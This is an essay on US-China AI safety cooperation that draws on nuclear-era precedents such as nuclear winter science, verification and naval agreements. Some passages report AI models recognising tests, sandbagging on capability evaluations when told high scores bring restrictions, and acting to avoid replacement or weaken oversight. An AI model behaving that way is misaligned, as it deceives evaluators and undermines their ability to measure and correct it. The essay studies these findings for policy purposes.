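Chinese and American AI researchers read each other's papers and build most of their leading models in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly checks the network's outputs and changes the weights slightly to reduce the network's mistakes. This description fits both OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and an engineer from either company could follow much of a technical talk by an engineer from the other.

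But engineers cannot work out from the method what the finished model will be able to do. They can read every weight without learning whether the model will write a computer virus or mislead its users, so they have to test it. The designers of the Bikini bomb could find the assumption that had misled them, but AI developers often cannot explain a surprising result. This is the main difference from nuclear physics, but it does not divide the two countries, because Chinese and American developers understand their models equally poorly.

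Two joint efforts give the best evidence of what American and Chinese experts agree on. The first is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026 under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. China nominated a member of its advisory panel, and two Tsinghua University professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were among the senior advisers. The American government did not back this edition, although many of its writers work at American universities.

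The other effort is a conference in Singapore where participants try to agree on what AI safety researchers should study. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) drew on an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) updated it after a second meeting in May 2026. Its contributors also included people from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

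The 2026 update contains several findings that its Chinese and Western contributors broadly accept:

- Nobody can yet use tests to rule out that a model has a particular harmful ability.
- Some models recognise when someone is testing them, which has already made some results unreliable.
- In experiments, models have sometimes acted to avoid replacement or to weaken human oversight, but as of July 2026 they lacked the abilities needed to escape human control altogether.
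- Developers cannot effectively safeguard open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones.

The last of these findings is more awkward for Chinese companies because Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of their leading models. Limits on publishing weights would hurt them more than they would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic, which mainly sell access. The contributors avoided that argument by leaving policy out and recommending research.

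Most of what the conference participants agreed on is a list of problems nobody knows how to solve. The list is still useful because each side learns from it which questions the other takes seriously. But people who travel to a conference on AI safety are more worried about AI than average, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese or American AI researchers think in general.

Experts disagree about loss of control. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues write that some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report divides the question into whether models will become capable enough, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people, and whether anyone will give them the access they need to do so. Experts can disagree about any of these.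 The report does not sort the optimists and pessimists by country, so there is no reason to assume that a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists would split along national lines.

Governments disagree about who should be in charge. The UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve a scientific panel on AI, with China in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against (Star Tribune, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*). An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. In *Seminar discusses global challenges and the need for shared governance*, a report for the state newspaper China Daily, Xu (2026) listed China among the supporters of Bengio's report and stressed the need for countries to coordinate. Neither position depends on a scientific finding, so agreement among scientists would not remove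 the American objection.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Measurement is the weakest part of the common ground. Evaluators test whether a model can do something dangerous by giving it tasks. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have been asked in the wrong way. The worst behaviour evaluators find is therefore only a lower limit on what the model might do.

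Suppose evaluators give a model 3,000 chances to misbehave and it never does. Using a statistical rule of thumb, they can divide three by the number of trials and be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 such cases. If users give it ten million similar chances a day, it could still misbehave almost 10,000 times daily. The estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, so evaluators learn very little from the 3,000 clean results if it recognises the tests and behaves better in them.

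The 2026 Consensus by Bengio and colleagues describes tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by the evaluation group Apollo Research. The model's output mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo decided the results were not reliable evidence of the model's real tendencies. In other experiments, models scored lower on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Seismologists monitoring nuclear tests did not have this problem. A country could muffle an explosion, but monitoring did not change how rock carried the waves.

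*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's assurance that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. The reviewers, who work at the American evaluation group METR, guessed that the company was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But they called the case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report, so they could not test the models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar doubts among its limitations, including that models might have greater hidden abilities than the company believes.

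METR had much better access for its second assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but they thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. They could not settle the question even with extensive private data, and Chinese and American officials would have to settle such questions with less data and less trust.

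### What an AI agreement could measure

Even the word "verification" could cause confusion, since it has two meanings and an AI agreement would need both kinds. In arms control, it means checking that the other party is keeping an agreement. The Singapore Consensus uses it in the engineering sense of showing that a system meets its specification.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, starts by turning broad aims into claims that someone could check. A claim such as "this data centre contains 50,000 chips" can be checked, while "we develop AI responsibly" is too vague. The paper sorts verification methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and acknowledges that some are much further from use than others. An agreement could apply such methods to computing hardware, training runs or finished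 models.

Hardware is the easiest part of AI to count. Each country could declare how many advanced chips it has and where they are. Inspectors could compare serial numbers with manufacturers' sales records, and a data centre's electricity use with the declared number of chips. Satellites could help find large undeclared sites. These checks would work less well for smuggled chips, or chips that a country makes itself and leaves out of its records.

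Checking a training run means finding out what the chips were doing. One test is whether a developer's figures are consistent. The number of calculations the hardware performed is roughly

*C* = *N* × *F* × *u* × *t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *F* is the number of calculations each can do per second, *u* is the share of that speed actually achieved, and *t* is the time in seconds. Training a standard model takes about six calculations for every weight and every token, or piece of text, in the training data. Suppose a developer declares a model with a trillion weights, trained on 50 trillion tokens. That should take about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and reaches 40% of that speed, 100,000 chips would need about 87 days. If the same chips ran for 200 days, the developer would have to explain the other 113.

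Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that a company could evade almost any limit on AI development by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. He supports slowing AI down and rates his confidence in the arguments as "medium".

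Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could account for its use of computing power. It would log each job's chip type, hours, model and the person responsible. It would then convert the hours to a common unit, separate research that makes models more capable from everything else, and publish the totals. In their example, capability research takes 66% of computing power without a slowdown and 20% with one. They concede that the basic method could not verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong motive to cheat. With extra safeguards, they think the error could fall to about 6%. If this is a share of a company's total computing power, a company with a million chips could hide the work of 60,000. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident that outsiders can verify and audit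 limits on frontier AI.

Someone has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, because counting chips and auditing their use would not show this. A foreign evaluator would want to keep the questions secret so that the developer could not train the model to pass, while the developer would want to keep the weights secret. In the 2026 Consensus, Bengio and colleagues suggest secure facilities in which neither side learns the other's secret. The evaluator would also need proof that the tested model was the one in use, perhaps from a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights. Even an honest test would have the weaknesses that METR found in Anthropic's testing.

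The easiest things to check therefore reveal the least about danger. This mismatch may be growing, because developers increasingly improve models after the main training run or by letting them compute for longer before they answer. Almost all such checking between the United States and China is still only a proposal. Outside evaluators do test some models, but usually by arrangement with the developer. The Singapore Consensus lists among its research topics hardware that could prove a country was keeping its commitments.

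### Sharing safety without sharing capability

Scientists who help a rival avoid accidents may also help it build better weapons. The United States faced this problem with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases in Europe found American weapons on allied aircraft with little to stop the allied crews from using them. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan. The United States had good reason to want the Soviet Union to copy the idea, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

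McNaughton disclosed that the locks existed and what they were for, but the government kept the circuits and codes secret. American scientists may also have explained the idea privately to Soviet colleagues, but the disclosure that can be attributed and dated came from an official speaking in public, so it is poor evidence for the value of scientists' meetings. Its effect is also uncertain, because although the Soviet Union developed its own locks, its leaders had always kept tight control of their warheads and might have developed them anyway.

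The locks were a favourable case because knowing that a bomb has a lock does not help anyone build a bigger bomb or guess the code. But they still had a military use, since a government can more comfortably station weapons close to the front, or with an ally's forces, if nobody there can fire them without permission.

Many AI safety methods are harder to separate from capability. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it easier to steer away from harm but also more useful, including to an army (Guest and Williams 2024, *Topics for track IIs*). Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, distinguish leaking such a method, which teaches a rival how to build something, from revealing how far one's own country has got. The second kind of leak can happen by accident. If the Americans at a meeting keep returning to AI-designed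 bioweapons, the Chinese may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an unreleased American model can design them.

Their list of safer topics includes:

- lessons from regulating AI and from testing models before release
- "red lines" that no developer should cross
- ways to keep dangerous models from reaching third countries
- published research on how an AI catastrophe might happen
- technical work that adds little capability, such as detecting unusual behaviour or preventing failures when several AI systems interact
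- tests for abilities that would help a model evade oversight

Most of the list is safe to discuss because it relies on public information, which should reassure an official who fears that any technical conversation with China gives something away. But scientists can read public information without meeting. Guest and Williams acknowledge that some discussions would be more productive if participants could describe what they had seen in unreleased AI models. They also point out that theorists disagree about whether secrecy makes a race safer. In one mathematical model, developers who know more about their rivals' progress take more risks. In a later model, this happens only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

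Song and colleagues were more hopeful in the 2025 Consensus. They compared AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share safety information because every crash hurts both. The comparison works best for accidents that have already happened. An airline can report a faulty valve without revealing how to build a better aircraft, but evidence of an AI model's dangers often also reveals what the model can do.

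Anthropic's dealings with METR illustrate the problem within a single country. Anthropic let METR see a large amount of private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. A Chinese scientist at a private meeting would have to take those conclusions on trust, or ask an American colleague for evidence that Anthropic would not let METR publish.

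## Nuclear winter and the need for a shared picture of catastrophe

In 1983 American and Soviet scientists began to warn that smoke from burning cities could chill much of the planet after a nuclear war. If they were right, a country that destroyed its enemy without losing a city might still starve. Both governments would then have the same reason to avoid a war, whatever they thought of each other. The equivalent for AI would be a danger that Washington and Beijing both accept as real, shared and worth restraint to avoid.

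### How smoke could cause a winter

A nuclear explosion over a city sets fire to buildings and fuel across a wide area. The fires produce soot, which absorbs sunlight very well, and the hot air carries it upwards. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the largest fires may push some of it into the stratosphere, where there is no rain and soot can stay for years. There, sunlight warms the soot and the surrounding air instead of the ground. The land cools, less water evaporates and less rain falls. Frost, darkness and drought then ruin harvests, including in countries that took no part in the war.

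Even slight cooling can do harm. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, pointed to the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia. It cooled the world by only about 1°C on average, but the following year brought such hard freezes that people in Europe and America called it the year without a summer. Nuclear tests had no such effect because they took place one at a time over many years, mostly in deserts and on atolls where there was little to burn.

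How dark it gets depends on the amount of smoke:

*T* = *e*^(−*kM*/*A*)

Here *T* is the fraction of light from an overhead sun that gets through, *M* is the mass of the smoke, *A* is the area it covers and *k* is the area of sunlight each gram absorbs. Scientists call *kM*/*A* the optical depth. If *k* is three square metres per gram and the smoke spreads evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, 50 million tonnes let through 56% of the light, 225 million tonnes about 7%, and 450 million tonnes about 0.5%. The first 50 million tonnes make far more difference than the last 225 million, so a fairly small war could darken the sky almost as much as a huge one if it burned enough cities.

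### The American and Soviet calculations

The chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke in 1982. An American group that had studied dust storms on Mars then calculated what it would do to temperatures. Their paper, *Nuclear winter* (1983), got the nickname TTAPS from the initials of its authors: Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They tried several dozen possible wars, and Sagan picked out five for readers of *Foreign Affairs*:

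| War | Megatons | Explosions | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5,000 | 10,400 | Attacks on military targets and cities |
| Military targets only | 3,000 | 2,250 | Dust but no fires |
| Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | The centres of 100 cities burn |
| Military targets, severe | 5,000 | 700 | No fires, but much more dust |
| Full war, severe | 10,000 | 16,160 | Attacks on military targets and cities |

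The group found that in many wars of several thousand megatons, average light could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. In the baseline war, the land stayed below freezing for about three months. Sagan added that a temperature drop of 12 to 15°C would wipe out American wheat and corn even if the farms and their supplies survived.

The most surprising scenario was a war against cities alone, which used less than 1% of the world's arsenals yet also cut light to a few per cent of normal. Sagan suggested that the climate would suffer severely beyond a very rough threshold of a few hundred explosions over cities. The two superpowers then had about 18,000 strategic warheads, so he wanted them to cut that number to a small percentage.

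The threshold depended on guesses about how much smoke the fires would produce. In the baseline war, 12,000 square kilometres of inner city burned, consuming 100 kilograms of material per square metre, and 1.1% of that material rose as smoke, or about 13 million tonnes. The suburbs, which covered a much larger area, added about 124 million tonnes, and forest fires supplied most of the rest of the 225 million total. For the war against cities alone, the group assumed that 3.3% of the burned material rose as smoke. With the baseline figure, the same fires would have produced a third as much smoke, and the effects of the small war would have been much less like those of the large one.

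TTAPS also treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, without winds or oceans. Sagan acknowledged that winds would spread the cold and might reduce the temperature drop by about 30%, for example from 40°C to 30°C. He thought other omissions, such as slower removal of the smoke by rain, could make things worse.

Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy's Computing Centre, produced the first three-dimensional simulation of a nuclear winter in 1983. Aleksandrov had introduced himself to the American climate modeller Larry Gates at a conference in Tashkent in 1977, according to the journalist Andrew Revkin. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that later exchanges gave him access to American Cray supercomputers, but the nuclear winter simulation ran on a much weaker Soviet machine. It used an adapted American atmospheric model from 1971, with two layers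 of air and a coarse grid of about 360 boxes covering the globe. Unlike TTAPS, the simulation included winds and an ocean that could cool.

The Soviet results were even colder than the American ones, partly because of a mistake. Goure (1986), in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*, explains that Aleksandrov and Stenchikov misread a number in TTAPS. Particles in the air absorb some light and deflect the rest, much of which still reaches the ground, but the Soviet modellers counted the deflected light as absorbed too. Michael MacCracken, an American climate modeller, calculated that this was equivalent to putting about a billion tonnes of smoke into the atmosphere. The Soviet modellers also chose a 10,000-megaton war, twice the size of the American baseline.

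The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency paid for Goure's study, which is openly hostile and treats most of the Soviet work as propaganda. But he is right about the mistake, which Stenchikov and an East German colleague corrected in 1985. They reduced the smoke's optical depth from 7 to 2.2. By the formula above, this increases the light from an overhead sun from about 0.1% to 11% of normal. Other Soviet writers continued to cite the colder results.

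In his article, Sagan thanked Aleksandrov, Velikhov and other Soviet scientists for organising "independent confirmations". A defector claimed that the KGB later promoted the theory. Whether or not it did, the confirmations were hardly independent, because the Soviet modellers took their model, war scenario and smoke estimates from the West. Two teams that start from the same guesses tend to reach the same answer, even if the guesses are wrong.

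### From the Moscow link to the milder estimates

The American scientists announced their findings at a conference in Washington on 31 October and 1 November 1983, where a satellite television link let them talk to colleagues in Moscow. Viewers could watch scientists from both countries agree that a nuclear war might ruin the climate. At the conference, Sagan asked the Soviets for the size of the dust particles from their old atmospheric tests, measurements of smoke from large Soviet fires, and their views on how a war would probably unfold. The Soviets did not provide this information, and almost a year later Turco complained that they had supplied "no substantial physical data".

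The two groups therefore reached the same conclusion without sharing much evidence. The seismologists in Kazakhstan did better three years later, when both sides could examine the same recordings. Sagan proposed a joint American and Soviet study of nuclear winter. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, refused because he thought Soviet scientists let politics affect their findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*. Perle had some grounds for suspicion, but a joint study would have been a good way to test it.

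American scientists soon revised the forecast themselves. In *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* (1984), Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson used a three-dimensional model and found that temperatures in the middle of a continent could fall well below freezing within days at any time of year. But their simulations held a thick layer of smoke in place for one to three weeks. Later models allowed rain to remove smoke as the weather changed. In *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 1986, Thompson and Schneider argued that the cold would be closer to autumn than to winter. They now considered a global apocalypse extremely unlikely, but they still expected severe damage to harvests and thought famine could kill more people than the explosions.

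This revision left a strong reason to avoid nuclear war, but it weakened Sagan's case for a threshold. A government warned in 1983 that nuclear war could end civilisation might reasonably have wondered in 1986 whether the scientists would retract other claims.

Research on nuclear winter revived in the 2000s with much better computers. In *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) describe models in which sunlight heats the soot and lifts it higher, a process the early models could not properly represent. In these models, 150 million tonnes of soot causes freezing summers over much of the Northern Hemisphere and disturbs the climate for more than a decade. A war between India and Pakistan that used 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs and produced 5 million tonnes of soot would cool the world by more than 1°C on average.

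The amount of soot remains the weak point in predictions of nuclear winter. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* notes that scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, dispute the severity of the effects. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues there simulated a burning city and found that most of its soot stayed too low in the atmosphere to last. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress ordered, proposes four scenarios for future study, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Its committee ran no models. It concluded that uncertainty builds up at every step and is relatively large in fire behaviour and human responses. Modern cities may burn quite differently from Hiroshima. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided.

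### What Reagan and Gorbachev made of it

Alan Robock and his co-authors credit nuclear winter theory with helping to end the nuclear arms race of the 1980s. Robock published some of the early calculations, and he and his colleagues say they were proud to have had a role. They argue that the Soviet collapse cannot explain the end of the arms race because it came later, in 1991. That rules out only one of the other explanations, and their best evidence is what the two leaders said.

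On 11 February 1985 Reagan told reporters that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war "would wipe out the Earth as we know it". He mentioned nuclear winter and the year without a summer. The transcript published by the Reagan Library (1985) shows that he had been asked whether his missile shield would protect cities or only missile sites, not about the effects of nuclear war, as Robock and colleagues say. Reagan was explaining why he wanted to stop as many warheads as possible. He accepted the danger, at least in public, and used it to justify the shield, which was the weapon Soviet scientists most wanted him to abandon.

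His officials reasoned similarly. In March 1985 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told Congress that a nuclear winter was possible and that this made deterrence and missile defence more important. Government researchers took the subject seriously. The National Security Archive (2022) published both a 1984 Defense Nuclear Agency briefing that refers to "atmospheric trauma" and the findings of a 1988 interagency study that projected severe disruption to food supplies. But officials who accepted the science could still support the policies they already preferred.

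Gorbachev's testimony is stronger. In *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (Salon, 2000), he said that American and Soviet models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. He was speaking about the environment, which had become his main cause, more than a decade after the events. He made less of the models in a 1994 interview quoted by Zubok, saying that he had felt no particular drama when he took control of the nuclear arsenal because he already knew how destructive it was, and mentioning that he had known about the report on nuclear winter. Zubok gives more weight to Gorbachev's wish to free money for reform and to the Chernobyl accident, which made the danger of radiation real to Soviet leaders.

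In December 1984 the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* predicted that the theory of nuclear winter alone would not change Soviet weapons programmes. The analysts had reports that officials had briefed Gromyko, but they did not know what Soviet leaders thought in private. They also pointed out that the Soviet Union might suffer more than the United States, since winds would quickly carry smoke there from America and Europe. The prediction came three months before Gorbachev took power, so it is more informative about the leaders he replaced.

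Those leaders had already accepted much of the picture. At Geneva in November 1985, Gorbachev and Reagan declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The statement surprised one of Reagan's advisers, but according to Zubok, the Politburo had agreed on this since the 1970s. It still kept building missiles, because its members also remembered the German invasion of 1941 and were determined never to be weaker than an enemy again.

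Nuclear winter probably strengthened Gorbachev's existing wish to disarm. The case that it changed Reagan's policy is much weaker. Lawrence Wittner argues in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that the administration had little interest in arms control at first and changed course because it listened to critics of the arms race. Fear of nuclear winter gave those critics another argument, but they had already held mass protests in European capitals and New York before TTAPS appeared.

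### Whether talks need a shared picture of catastrophe

The case for looking for a shared danger before anything else has three premises:

1. A government gives up a useful weapon or technology only to avoid something worse.
2. An agreement between rivals lasts only if both are trying to avoid the same thing. Otherwise one of them will leave when its own worry passes.
3. Scientists can help rivals reach an agreement only by first convincing both of them of that danger.

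If all three are true, a dialogue between countries with different fears is a waste of time until the scientists have led them to fear the same thing.

The first premise is close to a truism, but "something worse" need not be a catastrophe. When Soviet leaders accepted limits on missile defence in 1972, they kept their system around Moscow and gave up only the chance to build a nationwide one, which would have been expensive and probably ineffective. The second premise also fails in that case, because the two sides could sign for different reasons. Some Americans feared that defences would speed up the arms race, while Moscow had reason to fear an American system better than its own.

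The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed the day before the ABM Treaty, is an even clearer exception. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft followed each other closely and sometimes risked collision to make the other side give way. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* scraped against Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed in the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow agreed to them in 1970.

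Naval officers did most of the work under the agreement, which required ships to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side. The two navies met regularly to go over complaints, even after the invasion of Afghanistan had stopped most other military contact. Neither government had to give up any ships. Both navies wanted to keep their crews alive, and each could quickly see whether the other was complying. Dangerous manoeuvres continued, but the officers had an agreed way to deal with them.

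Both navies carried nuclear weapons, so a collision was frightening because it might start a war. A defender of the second premise could point to that fear, but the officers already shared it without any scientist having to persuade them. They spent their time on distances and signals.

The Cuban missile crisis is better evidence for the argument. Kennedy and Khrushchev both came close to a war neither wanted, and within a year they had set up a direct communications link and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The experience seems to have made both men more willing to take political risks. But the arsenals kept growing for another two decades, so even a danger both leaders had lived through produced only limited restraint.

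A shared picture of catastrophe therefore helps most when restraint means giving up something rivals believe they need. They can agree on signals between ships without such a picture, but they are unlikely to give up something they value that much unless both think that keeping it could ruin them. Even then, they may fear each other more than the catastrophe, as the Politburo did.

### Loss of control

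The closest thing to nuclear winter in AI is loss of control, because a system that escaped its developers would endanger every country, including the one that built it. In November 2023 the American and Chinese governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and that people might have trouble controlling it. Since then, Chinese leaders have generally been more willing than Trump to talk about this danger.

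At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for steps to "forestall loss of control" and for early-warning and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. The speech appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements by Chinese officials and scientists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, compiled the collection and chose statements that suggested China would cooperate. Some are vague, but others are quite specific, such as a Chinese ambassador's demand at the UN in 2023 that humans keep the ability to "press the stop button".

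In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't set policy, but because the party controls the journal, Chinese officials can now discuss the subject with less risk to their careers.

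Some Chinese scientists had said similar things for years. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and later said a superintelligence would see people the way people see ants. Andrew Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. Both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which serves as the country's AI safety institute. Their position makes them more likely to be heard, but it does not prove that Xi got his views from them.

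Other goals take up more of China's diplomacy. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke. It included more than 300 product launches, and the government released an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including security. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to host. Chinese officials present it as a way to deepen cooperation on innovation. This appeals to poorer countries. In the consultations before a UN meeting that month, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Xi may sincerely worry about loss of control and still care more about growth and influence.

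Trump began from a very different position, calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He had moved from dismissing the danger to saying that someone should manage it, but was still far from accepting it as a reason to slow down.

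The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in its first report that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Sagan had the same problem with nuclear war. He wrote that nobody could test its long-term effects by experiment, "at least not more than once". AI researchers can at least test the models they have. But if they present a worst case as the likely one, a milder estimate a few years later could make both governments distrust them, a risk nuclear winter researchers faced with the reappraisal of 1986.

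### Misuse and military accidents

Both governments already say they want to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing AI. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said the coming talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article. The next month Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to the most powerful models before release. Xi spoke in Shanghai of preventing "abuses and malicious use". A terrorist with an AI-designed virus would threaten both countries, and they can discuss that threat without either admitting that its own companies might lose control of their products.

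They could still disagree about the remedy. Keeping models away from criminals might mean restricting the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. According to the newsletter, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepts the need to cooperate on cyberattacks and AI-enabled fraud, but warns against using security as an all-purpose excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. She could see an American proposal to limit open weights as an attempt to hold China back.

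The United States and China have made their clearest commitments on military accidents. In 2024 they affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent says they have since agreed that humans should take part in all military decisions involving AI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University worries that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, much the same problem the US and Soviet navies had in the 1960s. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to extend the nuclear commitment to Britain, France and Russia, and to specify in more detail how to assess and control the risks.

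The 1972 precedent suggests that officers could agree on such things without settling whether AI might escape human control. Compliance would be harder to check, because nobody can see from outside whether a person or a program chose a target, whereas a ship's captain can see a gun turning towards him. Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends narrow ones on clearly shared risks, including exchanges about safety testing and a way to communicate about incidents.

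### A race for benefits

Narrow agreements would leave the race to build more capable AI largely untouched. To see why that race is harder to slow than the nuclear one, suppose a government compares what it would gain and lose by slowing down. It has reason to slow down if

*dL* > *B* + *rD*

Here *d* is how much slowing down reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and *L* is the loss if one happens. On the other side, *B* is the value of the benefits it gives up, *r* is how much slowing down raises the chance that its rival gets ahead, and *D* is the damage if that happens.

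For nuclear weapons in the 1970s, the right-hand side was often small. Another thousand warheads brought no medical or economic benefit, so giving them up saved money and *B* was negative. A country that fell somewhat behind could still destroy the other, which kept *D* low. Leaders could therefore accept some limits even if they thought a catastrophe unlikely. But many in both capitals intensely feared inferiority, which helps explain why the arsenals grew for so long.

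AI makes *B* large because the same models that might escape control also write software, help doctors and raise profits. It may make *D* large too, if the leader gains a lasting military advantage. Suppose slowing down reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units. The expected gain is 10. If slowing down also gives up benefits worth 4 and adds ten percentage points to the chance of a defeat that would mean a loss of 100, the expected loss is 14, and the government keeps racing. If its rival slows down as well and allows inspections, the added chance of defeat might fall to two percentage points. The expected loss is then 6, and slowing down makes sense.

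In this example, neither government changed its mind about the danger. Verification made agreement possible, which scientists might have hoped to do by persuasion. But if one government thinks slowing down would reduce the chance of catastrophe by only a tenth of a point, its expected gain is 1, which is less than it would give up even under a perfectly verified agreement. It would have to take the danger more seriously before agreeing, so the three premises are closer to right when an agreement requires such a large sacrifice.

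Scientists' warnings about the dangers of AI could also make the race worse if each government hears them as warnings about the other. A government told that AI may become powerful enough to overthrow its makers may conclude that whoever controls it first will dominate everyone else. American and Chinese officials might then each see the other country's lead as the catastrophe, especially while Washington limits the chips that China can buy. Cai has described this as a paradox, in which each side's search for security through technology leaves both less secure.

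## Epistemic communities and why expert agreement might change policy

Two governments can hear the same warning from their scientists and draw opposite conclusions. Political scientists use the theory of epistemic communities, meaning groups of experts who agree, to explain when such agreement changes policy. They based the theory partly on American nuclear arms control, and some advocates of AI dialogues have adopted both the theory and the example.

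### Haas's definition

Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share four things, which the campaign against ABMs can illustrate:

- **Values** give them a reason to act. The American opponents of ABMs wanted to make nuclear war less likely.
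- **Causal beliefs** connect policies with results. They believed that if one country defended its cities, the other would build more missiles.
- **Tests of validity** are the members' own standards for judging evidence. They accepted calculations of how many warheads would get past a defence.
- **A policy enterprise** is a practical aim to which they apply their expertise. They wanted the two governments to limit ABMs.

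The members can come from any discipline. What separates them from other groups is that they share both values and causal beliefs:

| Group | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | Keynesian economists |
| Interest group or social movement | Yes | No | Environmentalists campaigning against whaling |
| Profession | No | Yes | Economists as a whole |
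| Legislators and government agencies | No | No | A parliament |

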